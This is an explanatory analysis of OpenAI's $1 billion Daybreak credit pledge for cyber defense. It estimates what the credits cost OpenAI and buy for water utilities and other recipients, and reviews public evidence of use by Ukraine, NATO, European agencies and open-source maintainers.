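To show whether attacks have become more sophisticated, agencies would have to publish how many used a previously unknown flaw, how many reached well-protected systems, and how long the intruders took. A growing share of attacks using unknown flaws would support OpenAI's forecast. If nearly all attacks still began with known flaws or stolen passwords by next summer, the forecast would look wrong about sophistication, even if the number of attacks had multiplied.

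Cause is the hardest thing to establish, but investigators already have some of the evidence. When they gain access to an attacker's server, they can sometimes see which tools it ran, and perhaps which model. Even a rough count of attacks that used open-weight models, resold access or no AI, with water utilities and banks listed separately, would show whether restricting the best models is keeping them from the people who attack small towns.

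## What $1 billion in credits is worth

Unlike cash, credits aren't worth the same to the company that gives them and the utility that gets them. If a utility uses $20,000 in credits, it gains whatever the AI's work is worth to it, while OpenAI pays to run the models, which probably costs less than $20,000. If the utility never uses the credits, it gains nothing and OpenAI spends almost nothing.

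### List price and running cost

OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying its products, rose from 33% to 39% in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. At 39%, OpenAI spends about 61 cents to supply each dollar of sales. The research group Epoch AI estimated a similar ratio for the period around GPT-5, with running costs of $4 billion on $6 billion of revenue, or 67 cents per dollar.

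On these figures, $1 billion in credits would cost OpenAI between $600 million and $700 million if fully used. The estimate is rough because the margin is a company-wide average, and both costs and prices have changed since. OpenAI's engineers said they had found a way to halve the cost of running its models (Hess, *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half*, July 2026). But OpenAI has also made "aggressive price cuts" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), which reduce the margin. The cost would also be higher if OpenAI were short of computing power, because the credits would then take capacity from paying customers.

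Unused credits could matter more than the margin. The table is based on an assumed split of the pledge, with $900 million in credits and $100 million for training and support staff. OpenAI hasn't published the real split.

| Share of credits used | Use at list price | Cost to OpenAI, including $100 million for people |
|---|---|---|
| All | $900 million | $649 million |
| Half | $450 million | $375 million |
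| One tenth | $90 million | $155 million |

OpenAI could truthfully say in all three cases that it had offered $1 billion.

The table's figures also hold only if credits cover the full price. If the subsidy were a 50% discount instead, defenders would have to spend a dollar of their own for every dollar they received. OpenAI publishes list prices for Daybreak's models, although The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* complained that there was no list price to measure the pledge against. OpenAI does not publish the share of the price that it will pay.

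### What $20,000 buys

$1 billion over six months is about $167 million a month. Divided equally among the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, it would come to $20,000 each. The average would be lower if power companies, local governments and banks took equal shares too, and much higher if few organizations applied.

To estimate how many code reviews $20,000 would buy, suppose a utility wants to check a 100,000-line program. At ten tokens a line, reading it once takes a million tokens. If the model uses twenty times that amount to find and test possible flaws, and 90% of the tokens are input, one review takes 18 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens.

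OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to *Flagship models*, its price list from late November. The review would cost 18 × $2 plus 2 × $10, or $56. The table shows the same calculation for other models. The two GPT-5.6 prices come from OpenAI's October price list for large customers.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | One review | Reviews for $20,000 | Tokens for $20,000 |
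|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $56 | 357 | 7.1 billion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Blue) | $4 / $20 | $112 | 179 | 3.6 billion |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $224 | 89 | 1.8 billion |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (Red) | $12.50 / $75 | $375 | 53 | 1.1 billion |
| GPT-6 Cyber (Red) | $20 / $100 | $560 | 36 | 0.7 billion |

The number of tokens per review is the weakest assumption. If a review took ten times as many tokens, $20,000 would buy about 36 reviews with GPT-6.2 Sol. But OpenAI charges 95% less when that model rereads recently stored text, and 40% less for eligible work that can wait up to eight hours.

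One water system's $20,000 share buys a lot of AI work. A security team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, used just over 10 billion tokens in two years while building a system that finds and patches flaws automatically, according to the university's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens*. At GPT-6.2 Sol's price, $20,000 would buy about 70% as many tokens.

A small town would struggle to use it. It doesn't have 357 programs to review, and it often lacks the source code for the few it depends on. Professional programmers' spending gives an idea of how much one person uses. Anthropic's coding agent costs an average of about $13 per developer per working day, and less than $30 for 90% of users, according to company documents cited in Xu's article on AI prices for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. A technician who used a model that heavily every working day for six months would spend about $1,700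 at the average rate, or $3,900 at $30 a day.

### Who could use $167 million a month

Large organizations can use far more. NATO's peak of 300 billion tokens a month would cost about $840,000 at GPT-6.2 Sol's price, with the same mix of input and output. To use up $1 billion in six months, defenders would together need to use about 200 times that many tokens each month. If they all used GPT-6 Cyber, which costs ten times as much, the figure would be about 20 times.

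The 2,000 organizations that already had Daybreak in September would use the whole $1 billion if each spent $500,000 in credits. A big security company running agents all day could plausibly spend that much. A thousand small towns might use less than a handful of such companies, so the six-month target gives OpenAI a reason to favor large users.

Falling prices make the target harder to reach. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, cheap model for everyday work, by 80% (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). A credit spent on Luna now buys five times as many tokens, which helps a utility that already has credits, but defenders must do five times as much work to use up the same number of dollars.

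Prices can also go up. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI supplied by default to Blue customers in September, had launched at $5 and $30 per million tokens. The lower price in the table was a promotion due to end on 30 November. OpenAI promised a dollar amount, so how much work the credits buy depends on prices OpenAI sets.

### The same money spent on people

The median US pay for an information security analyst is roughly $125,000 a year. At that rate, $20,000 in cash would pay for about eight weeks of work. In that time, someone who knew the equipment could visit a small town's pump stations, list its modems, change the factory passwords and take exposed controllers off the open internet. That work would have done more to stop the July attacks than 357 code reviews.

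The full $1 billion in cash would pay 8,000 such people for a year, or one for every six community water systems. But nobody could hire 8,000 people with the right skills within six months, and many would need training before they could work on pumps. Credits have an advantage here, because OpenAI can add them to an approved account without recruiting anyone.

Even so, spending a small share of the pledge on people could help many organizations. The $100 million assumed above would pay 1,600 people for six months. If each spent every week with a different organization, they could make more than 41,000 week-long visits. Travel, equipment and management would reduce that number a lot, and recruitment would still be difficult. But for small utilities, the split between credits and hands-on help probably matters more than whether the total is $1 billion or $500 million.

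### Other pledges and public money

OpenAI's earlier cybersecurity offers were much smaller. In February 2026 it committed $10 million in API credits to cyber defense, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. The most similar program from a rival is Project Glasswing, for which Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for its Mythos model, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

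The OpenAI Foundation's separate $1 billion for 2026 is different because it goes through "external grants and programs", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). A group can use a cash grant to hire people.

| Commitment | Form | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July water attacks | Credits, access and technical help | Up to $1 million | Not stated |
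| OpenAI, February 2026 | Credits | $10 million | Not stated |
| OpenAI, for open-source software | Credits and direct support | $17 million | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Credits | Up to $100 million | Not stated |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Probably mostly credits | $1 billion | Six months (target) |
| OpenAI Foundation | Grants and programs | $1 billion | 2026 |
| Federal State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program | Grants | $1 billion | Four years |
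| Klobuchar and Schiff's proposal for water systems | Public funding | $600 million | Each year |

OpenAI's own offers may overlap, so adding them together could count some credits twice.

The most useful comparison is the federal grant program, which Congress gave $1 billion over four years in the 2021 infrastructure law, or about $21 million a month on average. OpenAI's pledge is eight times that rate at face value. But a town can spend a federal grant on a firewall, a contractor or a new modem, if the grant's rules allow it. If a town would have paid only $2,000 for the AI work it gets with $20,000 in credits, the credits are worth about $2,000 to it, and a $5,000 grant would help it more.

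Credits are also a poor replacement for the federal agreement that MS-ISAC's operator lost in 2025. That agreement supported shared services even for public bodies with nobody to run an AI model.

### What OpenAI can afford

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The pledge comes to $500 million a quarter at list price, or 5% of that revenue. If each dollar of credits costs OpenAI 61 cents, the pledge would cost about $305 million a quarter, or less than 3% of the loss.

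OpenAI was losing $1 billion about every eight and a half days, so the pledge makes little difference to its finances. The company also held more than $73 billion in cash and securities in the spring, according to The Decoder. It could afford to extend the program or replace some of the credits with cash, though a dollar of cash would cost it more than a dollar of credits.

### When the credits run out

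After the credits end, a small user's bill could be low. A water company running one review a month with GPT-6.2 Sol would pay $672 a year. A city department would pay $336 under OpenAI's half-price offer to governments. That is less than many towns spend on office software, and prices may fall further.

The bill would be a problem for an organization that relied on the models for continuous security work. If it used $20,000 in credits in six months, continuing at the same rate would cost $40,000 a year. A government could pay half that for Blue, but an electric cooperative or a community bank would probably pay the full amount.

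An organization can cut its use or switch to a cheaper model when the credits end. Leaving OpenAI is harder if staff know only its tools or if a contractor has connected them to the organization's other systems. Testing another supplier while the credits last would put recipients in a stronger position, but a town with one technician is unlikely to have time.

### Finding customers or helping quickly

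The cynical reading is that OpenAI is paying to acquire customers. Its sales and marketing spending rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. If the credits were fully used, they would cost OpenAI about $610 million, roughly a fifth of its average six-month sales and marketing spending in 2025. In return, thousands of organizations would learn to use its products, and some would start paying. Six months is enough time for them to get used to the products, but a utility often needs longer to finish its repairs.

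Banks and large power companies are attractive customers for OpenAI, and a free trial is a normal way to win them. The Next Web is right about this commercial motive, but it goes too far in saying that the subsidy installs OpenAI's models "inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking", because a model that reads a firewall's settings isn't operating the equipment behind it.

Small water systems are a much less attractive market. If all 50,000 spent $672 a year, OpenAI would earn about $34 million annually, less than it earns in eight hours at its third-quarter rate. Winning their business can't be the main reason to help them, although helping them may improve OpenAI's reputation with regulators and larger customers. OpenAI also doesn't get training data in return, at least through ChatGPT Enterprise, because it says it doesn't train its models on business customers' data.

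The charitable reading is that OpenAI is giving what it can supply fastest, before attackers have similar models, and that the short target is meant to make people hurry. But credits will help quickly only if the vetting is fast and the recipient has someone ready to use them.

The credits are probably marketing for some recipients and aid for others. Giving credits to a regional bank that could pay for them looks more like marketing, while giving credits and a visiting engineer to a town of 1,700 looks more like aid. How OpenAI divides the $1 billion between these kinds of organizations matters more than its motives.

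### What OpenAI could publish

The most useful figure would be the amount of credit used, at list price, by each type and size of organization, with new users separated from those that were already paying. OpenAI should also publish how much it spent on training and hands-on help. Heavy use by existing large customers would support the cynical reading, while the charitable reading would be more plausible if small organizations received most of the help, including staff time.

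The Next Web suggested judging the program by whether the 2,000 approved organizations become 20,000. That would show whether the program was reaching more defenders, but counting repairs would be better because an approved organization might never use a model. In its playbook for other companies, OpenAI suggests measuring whether fixes close security gaps faster without breaking services, and how much human effort and money the work takes.

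OpenAI already publishes some figures like these for open-source software. Its Daybreak page lists 1,885 issues across 65 projects, 661 patches, and 458 patches that maintainers accepted. For water utilities, OpenAI could publish how many exposed controllers they took offline, how many flaws they fixed and how many hours their staff spent, without naming any utility.

Figures from after March would be especially useful. If most small recipients lost access because they couldn't pay, the program would look like a free trial, even if OpenAI had meant well. A high renewal rate would be harder to interpret, because people keep paying both for tools that work and for tools that are hard to leave. OpenAI could make the rate easier to interpret by asking recipients who stayed whether they had tried another supplier, and by giving more time to those with unfinished repairs.

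## Who has used the program so far

In early December 2026, halfway through OpenAI's six-month target period, there was little public evidence of who had benefited. OpenAI does not appear to have said how much of the $1 billion defenders had used, and no American utility, community bank or town appears to have said publicly that it had received credits under the pledge. The best-documented users are Ukraine, NATO and several European cyber agencies, but only Ukraine's access is clearly linked to the pledge.

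### American utilities, banks and towns

When OpenAI announced the pledge in September, it said that 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were already using Daybreak. None of them had joined because of the new subsidy, so the figure is not a count of the program's users. OpenAI's examples were cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement. A county sheriff's office would count as local government, which is on the priority list, but a security company already has security staff. Without a later figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many organizations have joined since.

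Water systems got some help, but this was before the pledge. OpenAI says teams developed patches after the July attacks. That is the closest thing to a result from the water sector, and only OpenAI has reported it.

The pilot with MS-ISAC has not produced public results either. The Center for Internet Security announced it on 4 September. StateScoop named no participants in its report four days later, and none appear to have come forward since. Three months into a six-month pilot, it is too early to expect findings, but the center could already say how many organizations have started and how many are small.

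Utilities have good reasons to keep quiet. Naming a security supplier gives attackers information about a utility's defenses, and announcing a flaw is dangerous until it is fixed. The lack of named recipients is therefore weak evidence that nobody is using the credits. The lack of totals is harder to explain, because publishing them would not expose anyone. By late November, about three months after its launch, the much smaller Water Watch Center had reported how many water systems had contacted it and from how many states.

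Other OpenAI offers will make it harder to tell what the pledge has achieved. The half-price deal for governments that OpenAI agreed with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, started on 1 October. A city that began using Daybreak that month might have done so because of the discount, the credits or both. Federal agencies can also get the discount, but they are not on the pledge's priority list.

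On 1 December OpenAI also expanded its partnership with Amazon's cloud service, AWS. According to a notice on Newsroom America, the deal brings the GPT-6 Cyber models to Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models. It includes up to $25 million in credits and a joint program of "forward-deployed" engineers, who work directly with customers. A small utility could use that kind of help, but the notice did not connect the engineers or the credits to the pledge.

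### Open-source maintainers

Open-source maintainers are the only group on OpenAI's American priority list with detailed published results. By early November, maintainers had accepted 458 patches from the work OpenAI supports, up from 143 in an earlier count. The share of patches they accepted rose from 54% to 69%. This is encouraging, although part of the increase may come from maintainers reviewing patches that were already waiting at the first count.

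The number of issues found also grew quickly, from 858 to 1,885, so the gap between issues found and patches accepted doubled, from 715 to 1,427, even though the program pays experts to help with repairs.

The best-described case concerns PHP, an open-source programming language that runs many websites. OpenAI's 21 October post *Patch the Planet* reports that the security company Calif found a critical flaw in PHP using GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz, another security company, independently found and reported the same flaw and a second one. PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the details became public.

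Wiz's discovery is good evidence that the flaws were real. It also means PHP's maintainers would have learned of them without OpenAI's program. OpenAI's main contribution may have been coordination, since a flaw in software this common puts many websites at risk as soon as attackers learn about it.

The $1 billion probably did not pay for any of this. OpenAI wrote on 21 October that the PHP work had taken place over the previous two months, so the work began before the pledge. OpenAI does not say whether its $17 million for open-source security is part of the $1 billion.

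### Ukraine

Ukraine is the clearest case of the program reaching a new user. On 23 September, OpenAI announced that it would work with Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation to give the government access to Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team, CERT-UA, handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospital systems, energy and telecommunications.

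Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, presented the agreement in New York during the UN General Assembly. Kushneruk said Ukraine would use the models to respond to incidents, sort threats by urgency, analyze logins, list its systems, examine code and confirm vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (2026).

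Kushneruk emphasized speed over finding new flaws. During an incident, people have to search thousands of log entries for the few that matter, and a model can do much of that sorting. The aim was to help defenders act faster, "not to replace the cyber defender with AI." OpenAI's announcement instead emphasized finding software vulnerabilities and developing fixes. Both uses are plausible, but Kushneruk's requires trained people who can act on the entries the model selects.

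Ukraine has such people. It has been preparing to protect vital services since Russian military hackers cut off electricity in 2015, and its trains kept running after a cyberattack on the railway in 2025. Ukraine is therefore a promising place to use Daybreak, but results there would be a poor guide to how the program would work for a two-person utility like the one in Cavendish, Vermont.

Baker's reason for going to Ukraine, as quoted by Stan, was that the country "is already on the front line, and its defenders need support now". Baker also told the New York audience that OpenAI felt "urgency" to reach similar agreements with other governments and industries, because attackers would eventually get comparable tools.

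CyberScoop reported that OpenAI was "pledging over $1 billion in subsidized tokens" to support the initiative. This is almost certainly the same global pledge rather than a second billion for Ukraine alone. OpenAI had called the $1 billion a global commitment from the start, and its Daybreak site still gave the total as $1 billion in early November. Ukraine could also hardly use a separate $1 billion, since even NATO's peak use would cost less than $1 million a month at GPT-6.2 Sol's price.

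CyberScoop did not report Ukraine's share separately, so it is unclear how much of the $1 billion is left for others. The BBC reported that Ukraine's free access would include GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests at least Blue access but doesn't rule out Red.

By 17 November, less than eight weeks after OpenAI's offer, the ministry was using Daybreak, according to Zorz. That is fast for a government. It is less clear what the ministry has done with the models. Zorz's article says how many flaws other European users found but gives no figure for Ukraine, and a government at war has even more reason than a water utility to keep such details secret.

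### NATO and European cyber agencies

OpenAI's announcement of 17 November describes much heavier use by NATO, but nothing public shows that the pledge paid for it. OpenAI provides its cybersecurity models to NATO's core institutions through the alliance's Communications and Information Agency, which runs NATO's computer networks. The figure for NATO's use, up to 300 billion tokens a month, is a peak rather than an average, and OpenAI did not specify the period it covers, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) pointed out. Some or all of the use could therefore have come before September.

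NATO seems to regard OpenAI as a supplier whose costs it needs to understand. The agency's general manager, Dylan Browne, said that studying its token use would help it "optimise costs, evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions". NATO would have less reason to compare suppliers if it expected free access indefinitely.

The cost depends heavily on which models NATO uses. Using 300 billion tokens a month would cost about $10 million a year with GPT-6.2 Sol and about $100 million with GPT-6 Cyber. NATO's annual spending on cyber defense has grown from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026). NATO could easily afford GPT-6.2 Sol, but GPT-6 Cyber would take up a large part of that budget.

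The results from European agencies are more useful than NATO's token count because they include confirmed and fixed flaws. ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions, and all four now have fixes. ENISA also worked with CERT-EU, which protects those institutions' networks, to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible issues and confirmed 95% of them.

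OpenAI publicized these results, but the maintainers who checked the 88 issues work outside the company, so their confirmation is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own tests. It doesn't show how OpenAI's models compare with others, because the two agencies used several companies' models. The 95% also covers only the issues that maintainers had assessed, and these may have been the most convincing ones.

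Poland's case may be the most relevant to a small utility. CERT Polska, the national response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system on MikroTik's network equipment. The team's researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen.

A router can connect a pump station to the internet, so a router flaw could matter more to a water system than a web browser flaw. If a skilled team finds the flaw and the manufacturer fixes it, the update can protect every customer who installs it, including towns that have never heard of Daybreak. But CERT Polska had experts to direct the model and real equipment to test, and each town still has to update its own router.

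These agencies were probably already working with OpenAI. In June, before the pledge, Axios reported that OpenAI had partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. The users OpenAI described in November included France's cyber agency, ANSSI, and national agencies in Germany and Poland. Ukraine appears to be the only country that has joined since OpenAI promised to extend the pledge to "partner countries".

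### Who was promised priority and who has benefited

The table lists the groups OpenAI said it would help and what was public by early December about the help each had received. It includes help that OpenAI gave before the pledge or hasn't linked to it, because most rows would otherwise be almost empty.

| Group | Publicly known help or contact | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Water utilities | Unnamed teams developed patches after the July attacks | OpenAI only |
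| Electric grid operators | Some attended OpenAI's meetings | No company has confirmed using Daybreak |
| State and local governments | An offer to Michigan, and the MS-ISAC pilot | Michigan confirmed the offer, and the Center for Internet Security confirmed the pilot |
| Community and regional banks | No named recipient | Nobody |
| Nonprofits | No named recipient of credits | Nobody |
| Open-source maintainers | 458 accepted patches, and help with flaws in PHP | OpenAI, with Wiz finding the PHP flaws independently |
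| Partner countries | Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak | OpenAI, with a Ukrainian official confirming the agreement |

The users reporting the most results already had skilled staff. CERT Polska could test a router and Ukraine could assign experienced analysts, whereas a town first has to find time to apply. Large institutions also have press offices and benefit from announcing that they use advanced technology, so publicity may explain some of the difference.

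Community banks are the most surprising gap among the program's users, because they should be easier to help than water utilities. Some may be using the credits without announcing it, since a bank has little to gain from telling customers that it has been looking for vulnerabilities in its systems.

### Views in Congress

Naz Durakoğlu, minority staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said at the event where OpenAI announced its agreement with Ukraine that Democrats and Republicans agreed "pretty much across the board" that American operators of critical infrastructure should adopt defensive AI tools, as Ukraine was doing. She said Ukraine's experience had been a "wake-up call" for members of both parties, but that they still disagreed about regulation.

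A staff member gave this account of the mood in Congress at an OpenAI event, and it concerns defensive AI in general. It isn't evidence that Congress supports the $1 billion pledge or has examined its terms. Durakoğlu's committee deals with foreign policy, so other committees would write most of the rules for American water systems and banks.

CyberScoop did not say which regulations the parties disagreed about. They could be rules for AI developers or security standards for the utilities themselves, which many in the water industry have resisted. If the dispute is over utility standards, Durakoğlu's two points are easy to reconcile. Nearly everyone can support giving a town a free tool, but a rule that requires the town to replace its controllers raises the question of who will pay.

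Durakoğlu called keeping water, electricity and hospitals running "a basic duty of government". Senators Klobuchar and Schiff's proposal for water systems follows that view by combining security standards with public money. OpenAI's pledge is voluntary and needs no vote, so it avoids the dispute but can't require a utility to close an exposed connection.
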